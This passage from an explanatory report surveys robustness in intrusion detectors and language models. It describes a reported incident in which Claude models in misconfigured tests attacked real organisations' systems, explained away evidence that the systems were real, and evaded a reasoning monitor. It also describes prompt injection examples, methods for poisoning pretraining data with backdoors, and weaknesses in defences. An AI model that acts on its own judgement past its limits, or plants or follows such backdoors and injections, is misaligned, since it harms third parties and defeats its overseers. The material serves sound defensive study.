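This gives information about the sender but doesn't show whether it is malicious. In UNSW-NB15, another popular dataset, different machines generated the harmless and the malicious traffic. A model can therefore do very well by learning which machine sent each flow, a shortcut like using the notes on X-ray images.

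Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, tried to remove such shortcuts. They trained XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another to correct the errors of earlier ones, on UNSW-NB15. They then tested it on other flows from the same network and on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which comes from a different laboratory and contains mostly different attacks. They removed suspicious features in three stages:

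| Features removed | Features left | F1, same network | F1, other network | Attacks missed, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 36 | 0.997 | 0.05 | 96.6% |
| Also packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.03 | 98.5% |
| Also the server's TCP flags and both TCP window sizes | 29 | 0.997 | 0.81 | 12.9% |

The score on the same network hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed that two of the three models were useless elsewhere. Removing the packet lengths even made transfer slightly worse. Atif and Ali suggest that packet lengths contained useful information about attacks as well as clues about the machines. They conclude that the shortcut was spread over many features.

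A simpler explanation consistent with the table is that the three features removed last did most of the harm. Window sizes, which limit how much data a machine will accept at once, also depend on the operating system. Atif and Ali did not test removing only the last three features. The table also doesn't show how much the time-to-live mattered, because even the first model was trained without it.

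The 0.81 is probably optimistic too. Atif and Ali chose the final 29 features because they worked best on the second network, so that network was no longer entirely new to the model. With the same features but the training and test datasets swapped, XGBoost's F1 was only 0.07. They suggest, but did not test, that this is because the 2018 attacks mostly involve large volumes of traffic, so a model trained on them misses the attacks in UNSW-NB15 that produce less traffic.

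### One comparison, three rankings

Atif and Ali also compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a small language model that they fine-tuned to read each flow as a line of text with the names and values of its features. Which model came out ahead depended on the test:

| Test | XGBoost's F1 | RoBERTa's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same network (UNSW-NB15) | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| New network (CSE-CIC-IDS2018) | 0.812 | 0.658 |
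| Evasion on UNSW-NB15, at half strength | 0.772 | 0.945 |

On the new network, XGBoost led by 15 F1 points, which understates the difference. Half of the test flows were attacks, so a detector that flagged every flow would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. RoBERTa scored slightly lower. Both models caught 87% of the attacks, but RoBERTa also flagged 78% of the harmless flows, compared with 27% for XGBoost.

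In the evasion test, Atif and Ali moved the features of each attack towards those of the average harmless flow:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ.

Here x represents the attack's features, μ is the average of the harmless flows and ε is the strength of the change. If an attack has 1,000 packets and the average harmless flow has 20, the altered attack has 510 packets at ε = 0.5. RoBERTa led by 17 points at that strength and by 35 points at ε = 0.2, where XGBoost caught only 45% of the attacks. XGBoost partly recovered at ε = 0.4, although the attacks had become more like harmless traffic. Atif and Ali think this happens because decision trees compare features with fixed thresholds, so an altered flow can cross one threshold that helps the attacker and then another that makes detection more likely.

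These rankings are less certain than the gaps suggest, because Atif and Ali trained RoBERTa only once for each dataset. They trained a random forest with four random seeds, and its F1 score on the new network ranged from 0.57 to 0.76. The evasion method also moves every flow towards the same point regardless of the detector, so an adaptive attack that targeted RoBERTa's weaknesses might narrow or reverse the gap.

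RoBERTa is also far slower than XGBoost. In these tests, it handled on the order of 100 flows per second, while XGBoost handled about a million.

### Feature space and problem space

Atif and Ali's evasion test takes place in feature space. A real attacker works in problem space and has to send packets from which the exporter will compute the altered features. The attack also still has to work.

Suppose a flow carries 10,000 bytes in two seconds, a rate of 5,000 bytes per second. A feature-space attack could halve the rate without changing the byte count or duration, but no real traffic could produce that record. The attacker could halve the rate by pausing until the flow lasts four seconds, but this would also change the gaps between packets. If the aim is to flood a server, sending more slowly may make the attack fail. Some features, such as the size of the server's replies, are largely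 outside the attacker's control.

A feature-space test can therefore make a detector look weaker than it is, by including changes nobody could make. A poor search for damaging changes can make it look stronger than it is, as in image tests. Atif and Ali ruled out some impossible records, such as those with negative byte counts, but could not guarantee that the rest correspond to real traffic.

The choice of features can matter as much as the choice of model. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that a random forest's accuracy fell 73 percentage points from 99.98% when each feature could change by 0.01 standard deviations. A neural network kept 95.5%. They attribute the random forest's drop to the abrupt thresholds of decision trees and recommend neural networks.

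However, their features included each flow's identification number and time. If the times in a recording have a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 standard deviations is about 14 minutes, which may be enough to move a flow out of the period of a simulated attack. The forest's collapse may therefore be due more to a fragile shortcut in this dataset than to a general weakness of random forests.

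### Altered attacks and unfamiliar attacks

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, left out such identifiers, and random forests were almost unaffected. Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for zero-day attacks, which nobody has seen before. Security researchers want to know whether a detector will catch zero-day attacks, but they have few examples of them. Zaro planned to check the substitute against real attack families left out of training. The two gave very different results, and this difference became the subject of the study.

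Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and removed duplicate flows. The study compared a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks, a convolutional network and a transformer. For each detector, Zaro set the alert threshold so that about 1% of harmless flows would exceed it. All four caught at least 99.9% of unaltered attacks from families they had trained on. Two further tests followed:

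- Altered known attacks: Zaro kept the trained detector and changed the features of attacks in the test set. Only 42 of the 82 features could change, roughly those that the attacker's own traffic affects, and the largest change allowed would about double a typical feature. Zaro tried several search methods, including one designed for decision trees, and reported the lowest detection rate.
- Left-out families: Zaro removed one of six attack families from the training data, retrained the detector and tested it on the missing family, then did the same for the other five.

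The table shows the share of attack flows caught, averaged over five runs with different random samples. The average for left-out families covers all six, three of which the table does not list separately.

| Detector | Altered known attacks | Left-out families, average | Denial of service | Port scans | Password guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 98.8% | 48.1% | 57.3% |
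| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 3.8% | 6.9% | 2.3% |

All four caught every distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a server together, even when the training data contained none. This is probably because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which are similar enough.

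Altering known attacks tests a detector's algorithmic robustness, and leaving a family of attacks out of the training data tests its data robustness. Zaro's results show that a detector can do well on one test and badly on the other. An altered attack stays close to one the detector has learned, while a new family may have features that the detector associates with harmless traffic. Taori and colleagues found a similar gap between robustness to synthetic changes in images and robustness to natural ones.

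The first test was also a poor guide to which detector to choose. XGBoost and the random forest tied at 99.7% on altered attacks, but the forest caught almost twice as many flows from left-out families. However, both detectors did better than the neural networks on average in each test.

Most of the altered flows could not have come from real traffic. Zaro checked eight rules, such as the rate being equal to the bytes divided by the duration, and on average 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke a given rule. When Zaro recalculated the dependent features after every change, the detectors still caught between 93.2% and 99.8% of altered attacks. For the two tree-based detectors, an exact search showed that at least 99.8% of the flows it examined had no successful alteration within the limits. A weak search therefore does not explain their high scores, though this result applies only to feature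 space. The trees may rely on the server's replies, which this attacker could not change, but Zaro did not test that.

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the gap between the two tests ranged from 16 to 68 percentage points for the three detectors that Zaro ran.

### How new is a left-out family?

An attack family left out of training only approximates a new attack, because it came from the same laboratory, week and exporter as the rest of the data. A real zero-day attack may occur on a network the detector was not trained on. Atif and Ali's results suggest that even familiar attacks can be hard to catch on such a network.

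Chance also has a large effect on the results. The transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows in one repetition and none in the other four. The random forest caught over 80% of port-scan flows in two repetitions and about a quarter in the other three. A company that trains a detector once cannot tell from the detector's score on known attacks which outcome it got. The website attack family had only 32 test flows per repetition, so its results are weak evidence on their own.

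A detector can miss most of an attack's flows and still detect the attack. If a port scan produces 1,000 flows and the detector catches 5.8% of them, the analyst still gets about 58 alerts, much as a car can stop for a sign that it misses in most video frames. If an attack needs only one flow, the detector has only one chance to catch it. The convolutional network caught essentially no password-guessing flows when that attack family was new to it, so it would miss such an attack however many guesses it involved.

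Zaro did not test whether adversarial training would improve detection of left-out families. Adversarial training might only raise the already high scores on altered attacks.

### Changing the flow exporter

Companies can replace their flow exporter without changing the model. Suppose the old exporter closes a record after two minutes at most and the new one after one minute. A ten-minute download then produces ten records instead of five. If the model has learned to flag flows longer than 90 seconds, that pattern will never appear again. Every record is still valid, so the software reports no error.

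Pekar and Jozsa show how much one setting can change the number of flow records. They ran the same packets through the same exporter with two rules for ending a flow. For the Wednesday of CIC-IDS2017, they got 503,140 records when a closing signal did not end a flow and 865,413 when it did. For Tuesday's password guessing on a file server, the number of records nearly doubled, from 3,992 to 7,963.

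Pekar and Jozsa add that commercial exporters usually end a flow at the first closing signal. So although the leftover records that Engelen and colleagues removed are errors according to the TCP specification, a real network may produce them all the time. A model trained on the corrected data would have to classify these leftover records without having seen any in training.

In *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems*, Pinto, Vitorino and colleagues (2024) processed the packets of two datasets with a different exporter and trained new models on the results. For the first three days of CIC-IDS2017, a random forest's F1, averaged equally over all classes, rose from 84.24% to 98.38%. The models had only ten features, all related to timing, which may be why the exporter mattered more in this study than in Pekar and Jozsa's, where the forest had about four times as many.

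On UNSW-NB15, the forest's accuracy rose from 77.91% to 97.68%, but much of that gain may come from the larger share of harmless flows in the new records. Labelling every flow "harmless" would be correct for 78% of the original records and 93% of the new ones. The F1 average, which gives rare attacks equal weight, rose less, from 49.43% to 60.50%.

Each of these models was trained and tested on records from a single exporter. The experiment therefore shows that the exporter affects how well a model can learn to tell attacks apart, which is a matter of data robustness. Measuring the effect of replacing the exporter that supplies an existing model would require training the model on one exporter's records and testing it on the other's, with both exporters processing the same packets.

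### The analyst's workload

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but attacks are rare. Suppose a network has a million flows, of which 100 are attacks. The number of false alerts is

0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000.

Even if the detector catches all 100 attacks, only about 1% of its alerts are real. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take over 840 hours. The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector by its error rate without considering how rare attacks are. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, give a milder example, with one attack for every 100 harmless flows. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and has a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 100 false alerts for every 99 real ones.

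A million flows is a small amount of traffic. On the one day without attacks, the simulated users of CIC-IDS2017 generated between about 372,000 and 560,000 flows, depending on how the exporter grouped packets into flows. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same packets could therefore produce between about 3,700 and 5,600 false alerts.

Balanced test sets hide this problem. In Atif and Ali's study, XGBoost achieved an F1 of 0.997 on a test set in which half of the flows were attacks, and it raised alerts on 0.57% of the harmless flows. With 100 attacks in a million flows, the same detector would raise about 5,700 false alerts, so its precision would be 1.7% and its F1 about 0.03. At the false-alarm rates that Atif and Ali measured on the new network, XGBoost would raise about 275,000 false alerts and RoBERTa about 775,000.

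The false-alarm rate can also change after the developers set the threshold. When Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earlier part of each recording and tested them on the later part, the rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. In the example, that would add 4,000 to 6,000 false alerts, and overloaded reviewers tend to spend less time on each alert.

These figures may overstate the work, because alerts are often related. If a nightly backup triggers 3,000 alerts, an analyst can dismiss them all after one investigation. But an analyst who does this assumes that no attack is hidden among them.

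The other obvious remedy is a higher threshold. For half of the alerts in the example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate in Zaro's tests. That would make unfamiliar attacks even harder to catch. When port scans were missing from XGBoost's training data, a randomly chosen port-scan flow still scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless flow about 95% of the time. Yet only 10% of the port-scan flows passed the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, because the rest scored below the most unusual harmless traffic.

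## The three layers in language models

A language model reads text and continues it, one token at a time. Its developers pretrain it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. They then post-train it on smaller, selected sets of examples so that it answers questions, refuses harmful requests and uses software tools. A sign recogniser picks from a fixed list of labels, and a tester can state in numbers how far an image has changed. With open-ended text, both the change to the input and the result are harder to measure.

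### What counts as a small change

Testers of image classifiers can agree to let each colour value change by up to 8/255. For text, counting changed letters or words is a poor way to set such a limit, because adding "not" to a sentence about taking a medicine with food reverses its meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it. The natural set of inputs for a robustness test of a language model is therefore every rewording that keeps the meaning. A person or another model has to judge which rewordings do, and any mistakes they make affect the measured robustness.

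The correct output is also hard to define. Two good summaries of the same document may have hardly a phrase in common, so a tester can't simply check whether the output stayed the same. Many tests instead use questions with a single correct answer, which are easy to score but less informative about how models write the emails and reports people ask for.

Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, find that the field has no standard definition of robustness. They define it as consistent performance and intended behaviour, including accuracy, safety and fairness, under anything from natural noise to deliberate manipulation. This definition is nearly as broad as "any circumstances", and an assessor would still have to choose a target, a modifier and a tolerance.

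### Instructions and data in one channel

Input text can change the task a language model performs, whereas a sticker on a stop sign can change only the label an image recogniser gives. This is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) attributes prompt injection to this lack of separation, together with developers training the models to follow instructions.

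Training a model never to follow instructions it finds in documents would conflict with what users often want, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out. For example, a user might ask an AI agent (a model that can use tools) to summarise a bug report that refers to a second report. If the agent decides to summarise both, that is helpful, even though text in a document changed the task. An agent also has to follow a tool's manual to use the tool. The paper distinguishes these cases from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task. Current agents cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from.

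The harm also depends on the system around the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Developers can't inspect all of a model's pretraining text, so an attacker might get poisoned documents into it. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

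They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents inserted at random positions, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To detect the backdoor, they compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the model's output with and without the trigger.

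The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The result stayed the same even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20.

Whether an attack requires a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of documents matters most for large models. If an attack needed 0.1% of the training text, an attacker would have to place about 7,000 documents of this length to poison the 600-million-parameter model and about 155,000 to poison the 13-billion-parameter one. Developers could then make attacks harder by collecting more text. If 250 documents are enough for both models, collecting more text gives no such protection and may give the attacker more places to put poisoned documents.

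Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Another possible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so a million extra clean documents teach the model very little about how to respond to it.

An attack that needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents is also hard to filter out. If the attacker placed 2,500, a filter that catches 90% of them still leaves 250, however large the collection is. Levine and Feizi's voting method could in principle guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents, but the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes. This would require at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text, and votes are hard to count when every model writes a different paragraph.

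### Further clean training and other limits

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor gradually weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. Because they compared only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

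The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on a backdoor that made the model give harmful answers.

Souly and colleagues studied two simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, and more complicated ones may need more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, which every commercial model goes through.

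### What later studies add

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command the attacker chose. For models pretrained with 0.1% of the text poisoned, the table shows the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 tries produced that command.

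| Parameters | Trigger that occurs in ordinary text | Trigger that is a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor remained after clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. Without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples and did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests. As with the yellow square on road signs, a clean test set would not have revealed the backdoor.

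Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works makes the success rates look high. If all tries had the same independent chance of success, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per try and 10.5% to about 0.35%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

These results don't show that 250 documents are enough for a dangerous backdoor. Poisoning 0.1% of the text took about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts with the rare string. That figure comes from a single training run, and runs varied a lot. With about 500,000 documents, the average was 10.5%, but one run reached 20.0%.

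*SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered in fine-tuning. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, a backdoor that misused the model's tools never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. It became common from about 1,000. Because this backdoor needed more than 250 examples, that figure is probably best read as a result about one simple behaviour.

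Fine-tuning affects planted opinions differently from triggered commands. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. This raised the preference for the favoured company by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 19.0 points in the largest (1.3 billion). After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Larger models therefore kept less of the planted behaviour, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that ordinary fine-tuning examples weaken a general preference but not a backdoor, because they never contain the backdoor's trigger.

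Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text reaches a training set. They simulated additions to web pages and found that about 0.13% would get past the crawling and filtering steps of one public dataset. At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents in. Automation makes that feasible, but it takes much more effort than planting only 250 documents. Commercial developers may also filter more strictly.

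For overall quality, the percentage does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to corrupt more text as the dataset grows. One who wants a backdoor may not have to. Whether a language model is robust to poisoning therefore depends on which target the tester chooses.

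### Sensitivity to harmless rewording

The simplest test at the algorithmic layer is to ask a model the same question in different words. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models this way on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Rewording usually changed average accuracy only a little, but a model could get up to about 23% of the questions right with one wording and wrong with another.

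A model's average accuracy can be robust to rewording even when its individual answers are not. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after rewording, but 12 answers change from right to wrong and another 12 from wrong to right. The model is perfectly robust if the target is average accuracy, but the correctness of its individual answers changed in 24% of cases. A company comparing models may care mainly about the average, but a patient who asks one question about a medicine is affected only by that answer. The models often got a question right in at least one wording, which suggests that they had the knowledge but did not retrieve it reliably.

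*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. Replacing words lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points, while rearranging the grammar lowered it by 1.64. Some of the larger drop may come from replacements that slightly changed the meaning, since technical terms rarely have exact synonyms.

Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones when MMLU questions were reworded, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Perhaps larger models remember more of this widely published exam word for word and lose that advantage when the wording changes. If so, their original scores were too high, and the reworded test is fairer. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors and changes in spacing lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models it tested, and that commercial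 frontier models were similarly susceptible.

### Training a model to resist prompt injection

Developers can also train a model on documents that contain planted instructions and reward it for continuing the user's task. This resembles adversarial training, with the instructions in place of altered pixels. A separately trained detector can screen documents before the model reads them.

These defences have often done better in their developers' tests than in later ones. Jia, Shao and colleagues found that some evaluations had relied mainly on a single planted instruction, so they were weak evidence of how a defence would handle others. When they tested several recent defences more broadly, all did worse than reported, and generally worse still against adaptive attacks. Some detectors also raised many false alarms. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in image defences five years earlier.

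The earlier evaluations could also miss losses in usefulness. Several compared the defended and undefended models with a third, weaker model. If both beat it 90% of the time, they look equally good, although one may be far less accurate. Jia, Shao and colleagues measured accuracy directly and found that two of the trained defences, StruQ and SecAlign, reduced it substantially.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these losses. In the data used to train such defences, attacks tend to come late in the text, contain particular words and cover few topics. A model can then use these cues to tell attacks from harmless text without learning anything about harmful intent.

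To check for the first of these shortcuts, they put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A model with a good defence would answer both. The table gives the results for MMLU questions.

| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused | Second question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
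| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

With either defence, the models handled the first question much as before but often refused the second, apparently just because it came later. Adding one word that is common in attacks raised refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%, while adding other technical words did not. Accuracy also fell by up to 40% on topics missing from the defence's training data.

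Both models are old, and newer training data may be more varied. The tests also used only harmless text, so they measure false alarms, not missed attacks. But they show that a high rate of rejected attacks is weak evidence that a model has learned what an attack is.

Even a very good trained defence would not be a security boundary by itself. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a model that correctly blocks forbidden actions 99% of the time. If each malicious email had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 of them would succeed at least once with a probability of

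1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Real attackers can do better than this, because they don't choose their inputs at random.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

System designers can instead assume that text will sometimes deceive the model, and limit the consequences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. The designs vary in how strictly they apply this principle, and several can be combined.

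Take an assistant that can read a user's mailbox and send emails. The user writes, "Dana's latest email gives the date of the budget meeting. Send it to my manager." In a design that combines several of these ideas, the assistant would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request. It can choose tools, but it has not seen any emails.
2. It writes a plan: fetch Dana's latest email, extract the date, and send the date to the manager.
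3. Ordinary code turns the plan into permissions. For this task, the assistant may read one email and send one, and only to the manager's address from the user's contacts. It may not delete or forward anything.
4. The code fetches Dana's email and passes it to a second model, which has no tools.
5. The second model returns a day, a month and a year. The code rejects anything that is not a valid date.
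6. The code puts the date into the message, checks the recipient again and sends the email.

Suppose an attacker takes over Dana's account and hides an instruction in the email telling the assistant to forward the user's whole mailbox. The second model may try to follow the instruction, but it has no tool for forwarding emails, and the code rejects any answer that isn't a date. The planning model never reads the email, so the hidden instruction can't change the plan. The assistant withstands the attack at the system layer even if one of its models fails at the algorithmic layer.

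This protection comes from ordinary code, so it does not depend on how well either model recognises an attack, but the code must be correct and the permissions no wider than the task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that narrow permissions are harder to set for an agent than for a phone app, because an app's developer knows in advance what the app is for, while an agent's task is known only when the user types it. A follow-up question may then require new permissions after the agent has read untrusted text. Clearing the agent's memory before granting them would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

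### The price in usefulness

Some requests don't fit a fixed plan. When the user asks the assistant to decline the meeting if it falls on a Friday, the next action depends on the date in the email. In the strictest version of the design, the planning model can pass the date along but can't see it, so it can't decide whether to decline.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this rule. The second model may send the planning model only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developers wrote beforehand, none of which can contain a new instruction. The planning model can then decline the meeting because it is on a Friday.

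Jacob and colleagues applied this to a shopping agent, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent, and the success rate of prompt injection fell to zero in all three. They describe the agents' remaining usefulness as "strong" and "non-trivial". The shopping agent loses detail because it receives each customer review as two numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. A review that praises a jacket but warns that the sleeves are short might become a 7 for support, and the agent could not pass the warning on to a buyer with long arms.

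How much usefulness an agent loses depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who reason about the loss but don't measure it, expect an email assistant to lose little, because text in an email should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can't judge whether it needs a second query without reading the results of the first.

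### What remains unprotected

In the budget example, an attacker can still make the assistant send the wrong date, because the code can check that 12 March is a date but not that the meeting takes place on it. Similarly, a fake review can lead the shopping agent to give a product a high score even if the review contains no instruction. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude such misleading content from their guarantee.

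Free text is the larger gap. Suppose the user asks for a reply that gives the sender of an email whatever information the sender requested. The second model has to read the email, search the user's other messages and write several sentences. An instruction hidden in the email could make the model include something confidential, and the reply would go to the person who planted the instruction. The checks on the plan and the recipient would still pass, because the plan is unchanged and the recipient is correct.

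An email assistant could show the user every email before sending it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this would stop many attacks, since a user who asked for an email is usually willing to read it first. It works less well when the user is tired or listening to the email through a smartwatch, or when an alteration is hard to see. They expect confirmation to be cumbersome and easy to get past for an agent that runs dozens of technical commands.

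### When isolation and judgement both fail

Isolation can also fail without an attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents with its Claude models. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, in which a model had to find secret information on a fictional target's computer. Models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In seven test runs, models attacked or broke into real organisations' systems.

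In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet they saw was simulated. The September assessment revised this explanation to also fault the models for biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points midway through the incident and varied the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence without the task history were much more likely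 to interpret it as a sign of a real system.

The other cases were less clear-cut. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though in most reruns it carried on.

Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environments, a matter of system robustness, would have prevented all of the incidents. Better judgement could also have prevented the harm, because the models would not have used the open connection. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

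The safeguards were also less independent than they might seem. When Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, its new live monitors reliably blocked this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. The same faulty reasoning that led to the attack would therefore have hidden it from that monitor.

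## What tests of each layer say about the whole system

Developers usually test one layer at a time, because showing a sign recogniser 10,000 images costs far less than driving a car past 10,000 signs. They also need assumptions about how the car's parts work together before they can conclude anything about the whole car from these tests.

### From the parts to the whole

For a car with a road-sign recogniser, the argument goes like this:

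1. The data represent the conditions in which people will use the car.
2. The recogniser's error rate stays within a stated bound on a stated set of inputs.
3. The car delivers only inputs from that set to the recogniser.
4. The rest of the car handles the recogniser's remaining errors.
5. Therefore, the car is robust.

To show that the data represent the road, developers can compare them with recordings of actual driving and check the labels. Schnitzer and colleagues, whose driverless train uses a model to mark the track in camera images, explain that even careful annotators can produce faulty labels, since one might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track structure. They therefore want annotators to pass a test on the labelling rules, and an inspector to review a fixed share of the labels. They would also train one copy of the model on accurate labels and another on inaccurate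 ones, and limit how far the two may differ in performance. These checks can't reveal a condition that nobody thought of. Schnitzer and colleagues concede that it is hard to show a list of conditions is complete, so they add a search for unknown weaknesses.

Developers check that the recogniser meets its bound by measuring its accuracy under each condition, or sometimes by a proof. For the train, Schnitzer and colleagues set a separate threshold for each condition, such as sensor noise, poor light or droplets on the lens. They left out adversarial attacks because the project's risk analysis found them very unlikely. If that judgement is wrong, the model could pass every test and still fail under attack. A bound may also fail to hold for new images. A certificate from randomised smoothing covers every small change to one image, but developers can only estimate from test data how many images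 on the road would get a certificate, and the estimate becomes less reliable the more the test data differ from those images.

The premise about delivery is easy to overlook because the team that builds the recogniser may not control the camera. Engineers can support the premise by checking inputs and by testing the system with a dirty lens or disturbed software. The premise fails when something alters the images but leaves them valid, for example by swapping the red and blue channels.

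Suppose the car approaches 100,000 signs, and on 1% of approaches the image lies outside the tested set. The model tests give no bound for those 1,000 approaches, so in the worst case they all end in failure. On the other 99,000 the recogniser errs 2% of the time, which makes 1,980 errors. The map or the driver catches 95% of these and misses 99. The recogniser can therefore cause at most 1,099 failures. In general, the share of approaches that fail because of the model is at most

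q + (1 − q) × e × (1 − c),

where q is the share of inputs outside the tested set, e is the model's error rate inside it, and c is the share of those errors that the rest of the system catches. Halving e lowers the total only to about 1,050, while halving q lowers it to about 600. A manufacturer that keeps improving its recogniser's test score may be working on the smaller part of the problem.

The value of c has to come from errors that the recogniser actually makes. A driver who corrects 95% of errors scattered at random may correct only half of those that occur in fog, because fog also hides the sign from the driver. If all 1,980 errors occurred in fog and the driver corrected half, 990 would get through instead of 99. To measure c, testers can record the recogniser's errors in each condition and replay them in the complete car.

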